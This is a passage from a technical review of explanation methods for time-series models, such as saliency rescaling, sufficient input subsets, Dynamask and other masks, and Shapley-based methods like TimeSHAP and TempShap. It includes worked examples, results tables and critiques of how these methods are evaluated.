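2. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes. This sum is the time step's relevance. Repeat for every time step.
3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way.
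4. Multiply the relevance of the time step by that of the feature.

Suppose masking hour 7 changes the map by 4, masking heart rate at that hour changes it by 3, and masking temperature changes it by 0.5. The final scores are 12 for heart rate and 2 for temperature.

The table shows the results for a TCN. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The last two give the area under the curve of accuracy as more inputs are masked, where lower means accuracy fell faster.

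| Method | Precision-recall, fixed box | Precision-recall, moving box | Accuracy, fixed box | Accuracy, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 64.90 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 | 64.00 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 | 68.30 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 | 62.20 | 84.00 |

Rescaling raised the gradient's precision-recall score by about a fifth on the fixed box and by half on the moving one, though both scores remained far from 1. It did not clearly improve the maps from SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise to the input.

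For 50 features and 50 time steps, TSR needs 50 + 50 · 50 = 2,550 extra saliency maps if every time step passes the threshold, or 300 if only a tenth do. A faster variant needs 100 maps because it masks each whole time step and each whole feature once, then multiplies the time and feature scores. But it can't show that different features matter at different times. If heart rate matters only at hour 1 and temperature only at hour 2, with equal effects, it gives both features the same score at both hours.

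TSR also measures changes in the saliency map instead of changes in the prediction. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so gradient saliency with TSR would score everything zero. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring the change in the model's output. It was also much faster on four newer time-series models, taking 1.9 to 6.3 minutes, compared with 176 to 1,002 minutes for TSR with integrated gradients. These runs used real data, so they can't show which method finds the right inputs more often.

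### What planted inputs can establish

A planted input is informative about the label, but a model may not use it. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this, and their accuracy threshold does little to rule it out. By the calculation above, three cells are enough for 95.8% accuracy against independent noise, while a large box in their benchmark contains at least 875. If a model used only three cells, a faithful saliency map would appear to miss more than 99% of the box.

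*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features planted in artificial data. Low precision is stronger evidence against a method than low recall because the background carries no information about the class, though a trained network may still respond to some of it by accident.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) instead use the model's output to determine which inputs are important. They start with artificial pictures of birds, reduce each to an outline, and record the outline's distance from its centre as a series of up to 1,251 steps. They then remove a part, such as a wing or beak, and take the change in the model's output as that part's importance.

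The original bird dataset's training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar input. The time-series classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.63, but the test is still valid because it concerns what the classifier uses, whether or not its answers are right.

Removing one part at a time can still miss redundant parts. It can also change the length of the outline and shift the values that follow the removed part, so that part's score includes the effect of those changes.

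These tests mostly leave out the correlations found among real features. In the 2020 benchmark, each feature came from its own independent random process, whereas a patient's vital signs move together. A method could do well on independent features and still divide credit arbitrarily between blood pressure and heart rate. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that when readings depend on earlier readings, common scores mix direct influences with those that pass through other time steps. The paper judges explanations by whether they recover the network of dependencies the model has learned, though a score can fail that standard and still correctly identify which inputs change a prediction.

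### Newer architectures

Recent tests where the important inputs are known still find large differences between explanation methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found significant limitations in nine widely used methods across images, tables and time series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which proposes a competing mask method, found that integrated gradients marked unnecessarily large areas as important in examples from an artificial dataset.

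The best saliency method still depends on the model. In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), removing features one at a time was the best way to find the important features for the paper's own forecaster, especially on the harder artificial datasets. Integrated gradients worked better for iTransformer, a transformer-based forecaster.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) reports a closer match between Shapley-based explanations and known answers, but the month feature scored too low. The known answers came from the process that generated the data, so the low score could reflect an error in the explanation or in what the forecaster had learned about the yearly cycle.

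These results do not isolate fading over time. The same product of derivatives occurs in Mamba, a recent state space model, where a learned step size acts as a forgetting gate, according to *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025). In the models that *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) covers, however, each update's coefficients depend only on the current input, not on the previous state, so the state within one layer is a sum with one term per input, as in Foerster and colleagues' networks. If a term has shrunk to almost nothing, that layer's state has actually lost the input's contribution, although the input may have affected other layers.

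*READ* (2026) uses this structure to trace video models' predictions back to parts of earlier frames in a single forward pass. It reports faithfulness competitive with much slower methods, but it measures this on real videos, where the important inputs are not known.

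## Small subsets and masks that preserve a prediction

A saliency map scores every input, so someone who wants a short explanation still has to choose a cutoff. The alternative is to search directly for a small set of inputs that is enough to produce the prediction. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) calls such a set a sufficient input subset.

Their method explains decisions that a model makes when its score f(x) reaches a threshold τ. A subset S of the inputs is sufficient if

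f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S keeps the values in S and replaces all others with their averages in the data. The subset should also be minimal, like those in Camburu and colleagues' film reviews. The aim is the opposite of Li and colleagues' search for the fewest words whose removal reverses a decision.

### Backward selection

Trying every subset is impractical, since even 20 inputs have more than a million. Carter and colleagues use a faster search:

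1. Mask each remaining input in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest.
2. Repeat until no inputs remain, and record the order.
3. Restore the inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored inputs form the first subset.
4. Mask that subset and repeat the search on the other inputs. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

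Suppose a sepsis alarm has three yes-or-no features: high lactate (x_1), fast heart rate (x_2) and fever (x_3). Its score is

f = max(0.9 · x_1, 0.8 · x_2 · x_3)

and it sounds at 0.7. For simplicity, masking a feature sets it to 0. A patient with all three signs scores 0.9. Masking heart rate or fever leaves the score at 0.9, while masking lactate lowers it to 0.8. The algorithm therefore masks heart rate and fever first and lactate last. Lactate alone scores 0.9, so it is the first subset. With lactate masked, heart rate and fever together score 0.8 and neither is enough alone, so they form the second.

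Two separate subsets of the inputs are each enough to trigger this alarm. Someone who saw only the first might expect the alarm to stop once lactate returned to normal, but the second would still trigger it.

The subsets never overlap, so the algorithm can miss some sufficient ones. If an alarm sounds whenever any two of three signs are present, each of the three pairs is sufficient. But once the algorithm has found one pair, only one sign remains, and the search ends.

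Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single input from a subset lowers the score below the threshold, and that masking all the subsets together reverses the decision if any other inputs remain. The subsets may not be the smallest possible, because the search follows only one path. The method returns no subsets if the average input already reaches the threshold, since the decision is then the model's default.

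The search has to continue until it has masked every input because the score can recover after a drop. In one image of a handwritten 9, the network's score fell below the threshold of 0.7 partway through, then rose above it again as the algorithm masked more pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have given a much larger subset.

### Subsets in beer reviews and DNA

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the aroma rating in beer reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. For strongly positive or negative predictions, the median subset contained 3.9% of the review's words. They also built subsets from other methods' rankings, adding words from the top until the score reached the threshold:

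| Ranking | Median share of text | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Backward selection has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for exactly what the table measures. Still, the features that an attribution method ranks highest can be a poor choice of sufficient subset. Camburu and colleagues showed this with toy rules, and these results confirm it on a trained network.

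Most reviews had only one or two subsets. The subsets often differed from the sentences people had marked as describing the aroma. In one review, keeping only the marked sentences lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.62, so the LSTM had relied on words outside those sentences.

The subsets also showed differences between models with similar accuracy. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same reviews and found that the subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other. The convolutional network could reach the threshold from "delicious" or "very nice" alone, which might describe the taste. The LSTM relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma".

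In a second experiment, Carter and colleagues trained 422 convolutional networks, each to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 101 DNA letters. They usually found one subset per sequence, and these subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than those from other methods did. This is good evidence for the method if the networks had learned the real patterns, which Carter and colleagues infer from the networks' accuracy.

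### A mask over features and times

Backward selection takes a lot of computation for long recordings. With 31 features over 48 hours, the model has 1,488 inputs, so finding the first subset takes about 1.1 million model runs. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) presents Dynamask, which instead uses gradient descent to learn a mask with a value m_(t,i) between 0 and 1 for each feature i at each time t.

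Dynamask replaces a reading with nearby values of the same feature. In one version, the model receives

m_(t,i) · x_(t,i) + (1 − m_(t,i)) · μ_(t,i)

where μ_(t,i) is the feature's average over a window around time t. If heart rate is 80, 110 and 80 in successive hours, the three-hour average is 90. A mask value of 1 leaves the middle reading at 110, a value of 0 changes it to 90, and a value of 0.5 changes it to 100. Another version averages only past and current values, for forecasts where future ones are unknown.

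For a chosen share a of the inputs, Dynamask minimises

error + λ_a ‖sort(M) − r_a‖² + λ_c Σ |m_(t+1,i) − m_(t,i)|

The error measures how far the prediction moves from the original. The second term fixes the size of the mask by comparing all the mask values, sorted from lowest to highest, with r_a, a list of zeros followed by ones in which a is the fraction of ones. With four inputs and a = 0.5, r_a is (0, 0, 1, 1), and a mask with sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.15 before weighting. The last term is optional and penalizes jumps in the mask between one time step and the next.

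Crabbé and van der Schaar fit masks of different sizes and choose the smallest one that preserves the prediction with an error below a tolerance ε.

Replacing readings with nearby values keeps the series realistic, but it hides the importance of any feature that stays constant. If a patient's temperature is 39 °C throughout, its moving average is also 39 °C, so replacing it changes neither the input nor the error term. Dynamask can therefore leave temperature out of the mask even if the alarm depends entirely on the fever.

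When a model makes a prediction at every step, the error is summed over all the predictions, so a single mask shows which inputs mattered for the output as a whole. Seeing how the explanation changes from one prediction to the next would require a separate mask for each prediction.

### Dynamask on artificial and intensive-care data

Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a hand-written function of 50 features over 50 time steps, whose output is the sum of the squares of a few chosen inputs. Dynamask and four other methods, including integrated gradients, all identified these inputs with a precision of at least 0.99. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few features mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the other methods.

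The other methods can identify every relevant input and still have lower recall than Dynamask, because the recall score averages over many cut-offs. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients explain this function perfectly, giving each relevant input exactly its square and all others zero. But if three relevant inputs have scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.04, a cut-off of 0.5 finds only one of them. Dynamask does better because it pushes its values towards 0 or 1.

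The second experiment used a GRU and artificial series with three features and 200 time steps. A hidden state switched between two values and determined which of two features affected the label at each step. Dynamask had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for integrated gradients. With a cut-off of 0.5, integrated gradients marked 87% of the inputs as important and Dynamask marked 32%, close to the true share of one third. The gap was smaller when Crabbé and van der Schaar compared rankings, with an AUC of 0.93 for Dynamask and 0.91 for integrated gradients.

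Even here, the known answer may not describe the network. The GRU is not given the hidden state and has to infer it from the inputs, so a faithful explanation might also include features that provide information about the state without directly affecting the label.

In the third experiment, a GRU used 48 hours of data on 31 features from the MIMIC-III database to predict whether intensive-care patients would die. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced each method's top-ranked readings with the patient's own average for that feature. Replacing Dynamask's top-ranked readings changed the predicted probabilities most, although the predicted outcome rarely changed. This test cannot detect Dynamask's difficulty with constant features, because replacing a constant reading with the patient's average also has no effect.

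Such tests also favour masks in general. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* points out that Dynamask learns from the model's output, so it is almost bound to do well on tests that measure changes in that output.

### Scoring new observations with FIT and WinIT

FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the predictions as a sequence unfolds. It scores an observation by how far it shifts the model's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

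KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here q is the set of probabilities of the possible outcomes before the shift, and p is the set after it. The divergence is 0.22 if the predicted risk of death rises from 20% to 50%, and 0 if the risk stays the same.

An observation can matter without having an immediate effect. Suppose a model stores a laboratory result from hour 3 and uses it only when the patient develops a fever at hour 8. The result doesn't change the prediction at hour 3, so its score based on that hour alone is zero. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes WinIT, a 2023 method from Leung and colleagues that extends the scores over a window of time to capture such delays. A three-hour window would still miss the effect in this example, which comes five hours later.

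In the experiment with the hidden state, FIT had a precision of only 0.44 and a recall of 0.60. But Tonekaboni and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a method finds the important feature when the state changes, while Crabbé and van der Schaar tested for it at every time step. An observation that agrees with the model's current prediction barely changes the predicted probabilities, so a low score at those steps is consistent with what FIT measures.

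### Learned replacements and later masks

Extrmask (Enguehard, 2023) trains a neural network to choose the replacement values instead of using a fixed rule such as a moving average. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that built on Dynamask. Learned replacements could handle the patient with a constant fever, since the network can substitute a normal temperature. But without some restriction, the network could fill in values that produce the original prediction by themselves. The mask could then discard every real reading, which would undermine the explanation.

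ContraLSP (2024) adds a constraint on the replacements through contrastive learning, which trains a network to make some examples similar and others different.

TimeX (2023) trains a second model to behave like the original and handle masked inputs. This avoids giving the original model unusual inputs, but the explanation describes the second model, so it is faithful to the original only where the two work the same way. TimeX++ (2024) also limits how much information the explanation can carry and generates new inputs that are meant to resemble real data.

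A rhythm in a brain recording may continue throughout the recording, so a mask over time would have to keep the whole recording. XACT, a method by Frehr and colleagues, instead splits the series into components at different frequencies and times, masks the components and then rebuilds the series. On artificial data, it marked fewer irrelevant components as important than the methods they compared it with. On two real datasets, no method was best by every measure.

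In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that the segments a mask selects should be necessary as well as sufficient, meaning that removing them should change the prediction. They reason that a mask chosen only to preserve the prediction may keep a segment that merely accompanies the one the model needs.

Their example is a heart recording in which one part of the signal rises in some leads and falls in others during a heart attack. They describe a model that could diagnose the heart attack from either the rise or the fall alone, but that changes its prediction if the rise is masked. Masking the rise leaves the fall in place, so both claims can be true only if the rest of the recording counts against the diagnosis.

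Requiring a set to be both sufficient and necessary does not always reveal the model's rule either. In the sepsis alarm, lactate alone is sufficient but not necessary, and the same is true of heart rate and fever together. The smallest sets with both properties are lactate with heart rate and lactate with fever, and neither matches one of the two conditions that trigger the alarm.

To estimate necessity, Ma and colleagues learn a model of the hidden factors behind the series. They change one factor at a single time step, calculate the effects on the other factors and on later steps, and turn the result back into a series for the classifier. They report that this identifies the important segments more accurately than earlier methods. The estimate depends on the learned model as well as the classifier, so a mistake about how the factors affect one another could make a segment seem necessary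 when it is not.

### Positive and negative effects that cancel

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that masks have outscored integrated gradients on the usual deletion test for the wrong reason. When the test removes many top-ranked inputs together, the effects of those that raise the prediction can cancel the effects of those that lower it.

Suppose removing input A lowers the predicted probability by 0.3, removing B raises it by 0.3, removing C or D lowers it by 0.05, and these effects add. A method that ranks A and B first has found the two most influential inputs, but removing both leaves the probability unchanged. Removing C and D lowers it by 0.1, so a method that ranks them first appears better when methods are scored by the drop in probability.

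Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the inputs one at a time and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σ_k ‖F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))‖₁

Here x_k is the series after k removals, F gives the probability of every class, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over the classes. If we count only the predicted class, A and B now score 0.6 and C and D score 0.1. A companion measure removes the lowest-ranked inputs first, which should change the probabilities little if the ranking is good.

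Jang and colleagues compared methods on a GRU that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III. They removed inputs by setting them to zero. The table's second column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after they masked the top 20% of inputs at once (lower is better). The third shows the CPD for the top 50 inputs (higher is better).

| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 |
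| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX | 97.4% | 0.064 |
| TimeX++ | 98.7% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

ContraLSP was best on the older measure and worst on the new one. Jang and colleagues also showed that the order of methods on the older measure can easily change. When they masked 10% of the inputs, ranking inputs by the absolute size of their integrated gradients scores left 97.4% of predictions unchanged, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask. When they ranked inputs by the same scores but kept the signs, so that inputs with the same direction of effect came first, the figure fell to 85.5%.

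This is strong evidence that the older test rewards removing inputs that push the prediction in the same direction, but it doesn't show that CPD is neutral. If every removed input supports the prediction, the probability can only fall, so the total change cannot exceed the original probability. If the inputs push in both directions, the probability can rise and fall repeatedly, and the total has no such limit. For example, 50 removals that each change the probability by 0.1 would give a total of 5. CPD therefore favours rankings that mix positive and negative effects, and Jang and colleagues warn that deliberately alternating them can inflate the score.

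The masks were also designed for a different purpose, which is to find a subset of inputs sufficient to preserve the prediction. Like Camburu and colleagues' minimal subsets, such a subset can leave out two inputs whose effects cancel. CPD penalises this omission. The penalty is appropriate for someone who wants to know everything that influenced the model, but the subset may still be sufficient.

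TIMING modifies integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the ordinary method scales down the whole series together, so a heart rate of 100 and a blood pressure of 120 become 50 and 60 halfway along the path. TIMING leaves randomly chosen stretches of the series at their actual values and scales down the rest. This keeps the intermediate inputs closer to real ones and shows how the model responds when the usual relationships over time are disrupted, but the attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

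TIMING improved only slightly on integrated gradients for intensive-care data, from 0.342 to 0.366 with standard errors of 0.021. Across six real datasets, with 10% of inputs replaced by zero, the improvement ranged from 1% to 110%. Most of the difference between masks and TIMING therefore comes from integrated gradients, which predate all the masks in the table.

The ranking changed again on artificial data, where the inputs that generated the labels are known. In one dataset, ContraLSP had higher precision (0.97 against 0.92) and recall (0.85 against 0.43) than integrated gradients, but lower CPD (0.158 against 0.196). Jang and colleagues give more weight to CPD because a model does not have to use the inputs that generated the labels.

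They also repeated the experiment with the hidden state, and their results differ sharply from those of Crabbé and van der Schaar:

| Method | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Masking one input at a time | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

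If one input in three mattered in both versions, Dynamask's precision in 2025 was no better than chance. The teams may have generated the data, scaled the scores or tuned the methods differently. Dynamask's lead in the original experiment does not seem to hold in another implementation.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A more basic objection to subsets, masks and deletion tests is that masking can produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's response may then reflect how unusual the input is rather than the missing information. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* calls this a critical flaw in explanations that work by changing the input.

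Sufficient input subsets are especially prone to this problem. When a subset keeps 3.9% of a review's words, the same average vector replaces each of the others, more than 96% of the review, and no real review looks like that. Carter and colleagues describe their method as fully faithful to the model. It does report exactly what the model does with the masked input, but the model may handle a complete review differently. The score for the image of a 9 recovered as more pixels were removed, which suggests that a network can respond erratically to masked inputs.

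The value that replaces a masked input can greatly change the measured effect. In the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues found that replacing a word with the average vector changed predictions about as much as replacing it with a random word, while using a vector of zeros or deleting the word changed them more. In Jang and colleagues' intensive-care test, the CPD of integrated gradients was 0.342 when zeros replaced the readings and 0.172 when averages did, so about half of the measured effect depended on the replacement. Integrated gradients still scored higher than Extrmask with averages, 0.243 to 0.154 in a test that masked 10% of the inputs, so their advantage did not come only from using zero as both the baseline and the replacement.

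*CoLaX* (2026) fills each masked segment with a straight line to avoid artificial jumps at its edges. Like Dynamask's moving average, this line hides very little when the feature is constant or changes steadily.

A method can also generate replacements for the masked values. According to *TimeSAE* (2026), TimeX++ generates inputs that stay within the range of the original data and keep the same label. This requires training another model, whose errors can distort the explanation. A good generator can also restore the information the mask was meant to remove. If heart rate is 98 at hour 6 and 102 at hour 8, a generator will probably fill in about 100 at hour 7. If the real reading was 100, the prediction will not change, even if the model being explained relies heavily on that reading.

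More realistic replacements therefore make it harder to isolate one input from others that carry the same information. The loan and gene examples from Chen, Janizek and colleagues involved the same trade-off.

Retraining avoids giving a model inputs unlike its training data. *TimeSliver* (2026) ranks the time points, keeps only the highest-ranked and trains new models on them. It repeats this with larger subsets and averages the accuracy over four types of network. Testing five explanation methods at ten subset sizes on all four types would take 200 training runs. As with the retrained digit autoencoders, the original model may have used different inputs from the retrained ones.

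The masking pattern can also reveal the original model's prediction. Suppose a method always keeps the first half of a series when the model predicts survival and the second half when it predicts death. A retrained network could reproduce those predictions from which half is missing, even if the readings were noise. High accuracy after retraining would then not be evidence that the method had found the right inputs. One control is to give the new network only the pattern of masked and unmasked points and measure how well it predicts the label.

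## Features and time spans in forecasting models

A Shapley calculation divides credit among players, which can be single readings or groups of readings. Each coalition to run is a set of players that keep their real values while the method replaces the rest. Grouping readings reduces the number of coalitions. Four features recorded hourly for six hours give 24 readings, and treating each as a player gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million, coalitions. Grouping the features into two pairs and the hours into three two-hour spans leaves six players and 64 coalitions.

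The drawback is that each group gets a single score. Suppose the effects are additive and the four readings in one group contribute 0.4, −0.3, 0 and 0. The group scores 0.1, the same as a group of four readings that contribute 0.025 each. A reader couldn't tell from the scores that the first group contains a reading with a large effect.

### Scores for features, events and cells

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains recurrent networks that classify sequences of events. Some earlier work had applied SHAP to such networks by freezing the hidden state and replacing only the current readings, which assigns all the importance to the last time step. TimeSHAP instead replaces values throughout the sequence with their averages in the training data. It scores a feature by replacing it at every time step, and an event by replacing all the features at one time step. It can also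 score a cell, which is one feature at one time step. The feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real sequence and its output for the fully averaged one, as do the event scores.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a GRU that detects stolen bank accounts from logins, transactions and changes to account settings. The median sequence had about 139 events, too many for exact Shapley values, so TimeSHAP first merges old events into one player. It splits the sequence into an older and a recent part and calculates the older part's Shapley value from four model outputs. For example, suppose the fraud score is 0.05 with both parts replaced, 0.08 with only the older part kept, 0.80 with only the recent part kept and 0.81 with both kept. The older part raises the score by 0.03 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the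 average, 0.02. The split starts just before the latest event and moves back one event at a time until the older part's value falls below a threshold, here 0.025.

With this threshold, the median number of players fell to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. The relative standard deviation of event scores over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so repeated runs still differed a great deal. The merging can also hide events that matter. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their combined value is near zero, so the algorithm merges them.

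When TimeSHAP explains individual cells (one feature at one event), it keeps a cell separate only if both its feature and its event are important, and groups the rest. With three important features and two important events, this leaves 13 players and 8,192 coalitions. Without grouping, a table of 10 features and 60 events would have 2^600 coalitions.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score when the model first flagged an account. In one case, the latest event contributed almost nothing (0.001), while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, a pattern fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. The client's age also ranked high, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

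These findings make the scores plausible, and the audit gives some independent support for the age score, but Bento and colleagues do not report a deletion test. Two features scored zero in every sequence because their values never varied. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, however the model uses it, as with the constant fever in Dynamask.

TimeSHAP explains a single prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts it to models that make a prediction about an intensive-care patient at every time step. The adapted method repeats the calculation for each prediction, using the inputs available up to that step.

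### Groups and segments chosen from the data

Each event in TimeSHAP includes all the features. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) argue that a model's evidence often consists of several features changing together over a limited period, so they use blocks of features and time as the players in the Shapley calculation.

The method forms the feature groups once, from the training data. For each pair of features, it calculates the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that also detects relationships a correlation coefficient misses, such as y = x² when x is symmetric around zero. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly dependent features.

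The time segments depend on the series being explained. For each feature group, the method tries every possible cut and compares the readings before and after it using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It accepts a cut if the difference is larger than shuffled data would usually produce, then searches for further cuts on both sides. Each player is one feature group during one segment, and the method estimates Shapley values by adding the players in random orders. Heart recordings with 12,000 readings were reduced to about 32 players on average.

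Kim and Park compared methods on a bidirectional LSTM by removing the highest-scoring readings and measuring how much the prediction error rose. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Phone motion sensors | Transformer load | Heart recordings | S&P 500 returns (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
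| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

GroupSegment-SHAP did best on all four datasets, and again when a transformer or a Mamba network replaced the LSTM. But all the methods were limited to the same number of model runs, and a method with fewer players probably gets more precise scores from a small number of runs. The comparison therefore may not show that the blocks match what the model uses.

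Kim and Park tested their method on artificial data in which a known block of grouped features and time segments determined the target. The readings it selected had an average overlap of 0.403 with the true ones, compared with 0.324 for SequenceSHAP and 0.081 for TimeSHAP. Kim and Park caution that this block structure may favour their method.

The groups describe the data, not the model. If PM2.5 and PM10 form one group, their joint score cannot show that the model ignores PM10. The clustering can also group features oddly. In the stock-market data, it put the day's opening, lowest and closing prices together but left the highest price on its own.

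*GRAIL* (2026) uses a Shapley-type score with two levels, features and the time regions within them, to keep some of the detail inside a group. It fills in removed values with a conditional generator to keep the altered series realistic.

### When and how much a feature matters

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) again treats each single reading as a player. Its forecasting models use the last 24 steps to predict the next 24, and TempShap scores each reading separately for each forecast step. Averaging the absolute scores over series and forecast steps shows when in the input a feature matters. Averaging them over series and input times instead shows how much the feature matters for each forecast step.

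The scores divide up the reduction in squared error, not the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 0 when both its readings are at their averages. The first reading adds 1 to the forecast, the second adds 2, and the true outcome is 3. The squared error is 9 with neither reading, 4 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 0 with both. Adding the first reading and then the second reduces the error by 5 and then by 4. In the reverse order, the second reduces it by 8 and the first by 1. Averaging each reading's reductions over the two orders gives its Shapley value, which is 3 for the first and 6 for the second.

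If the true outcome is instead 0, the forecast is still 3, but the readings increase the error, and their scores become −3 and −6. TempShap therefore requires the true outcome, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a way to explain errors after the fact.

The example also shows how they reduce computation. They add readings in a random order and then in the reverse order, and average the results. For a linear forecaster, squared error is a sum of terms that each involve at most two readings. Each reading in a pair comes first in exactly one of the two orders, so a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values. Other forecasters need many such pairs of orders. With 32 pairs of orders, the profile over input time was stable in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, but not for a transformer trained on exchange rates.

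Zhao and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right times on artificial data in which one feature mattered only around input step 9 and another only around step 17. TempShap placed their importance at steps 9.4 and 16.4 on average. GroupSegment-SHAP placed it at steps 13.0 and 11.5 and did not rank the two features highest. This reverses the result on Kim and Park's artificial data, but the design of the data again favored one method, because separate features with narrow time windows suit a method that scores single readings.

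On real data, most of the importance profiles over input time were nearly flat. Time steps run from 0 (oldest) to 23 (newest), so a completely flat profile has an average time of importance of 11.5. The observed averages ranged from 11.4 to 14.3. For these forecasting models, knowing when an input matters adds little to knowing which feature matters.

The result of the deletion test depended on how the deleted readings were replaced. Zhao and colleagues compared TempShap with PAX-TS, which measures the effect of small local changes to the input, in 27 training runs, three for each combination of three datasets and three types of model. TempShap's ranking was better in 24 runs when averages replaced the deleted readings, but in only 3 when the replacements were values predicted from the remaining readings. TempShap also used averages as replacements when calculating its scores. Predicted values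 restore part of the deleted information, so the two tests favor different rankings.

### Lags from the movement of latent states

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, try to find the important lags from a model's latent states. (This is a different Li from the one who led the work on representation erasure.) They slide the input window along the series one step at a time, record the latent state Z for each window, and measure how far it moves:

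m_τ = ‖Z_(τ+1) − Z_τ‖

The score for lag j and forecast step h is a weighted sum of the latest movements before the forecast at time t:

S(j, h) = Σ_a m_(t−1−a) · exp(−a / s_h), with a running from 0 to j − 1

The constant s_h grows with h, so older movements get more weight in more distant forecasts. A softmax then turns the scores for each forecast step into shares that add up to 1. The result is a grid of lags by forecast steps, with no breakdown by feature.

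The formula has no term for how the forecast responds to movement in the latent state, which can move a long way in a direction that has no effect on the forecast. The differences between forecast steps come from the chosen constants s_h. Like RNNVis, the formula measures changes in the latent state and describes what causes them, but doesn't test how they affect the prediction.

Another problem with the printed formula is that it ranks the lags in the same order for every series. Each lag adds a term that cannot be negative to the previous lag's score, so the score never falls as the lag increases. For example, if the last three movements, newest first, are 2, 1 and 3, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the scores for lags 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2.5 and 3.25. The published example for weather data instead gives most weight to recent lags, so the code may number the lags in reverse or use a different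 formula. If only the numbering differs, the method always ranks the newest lags first.

The preliminary comparison used MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model. Li and colleagues replaced the top-ranked lags with averages and counted a forecast step as a pass if the forecast changed by a minimum amount and by more than it did when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. The table gives the percentage of passes:

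| Method | Weather | Influenza | Exchange rates | Transformer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, latent movement | 96.3 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| NVExplain with linear models | 72.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 96.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 99.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Random ranking | 7.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

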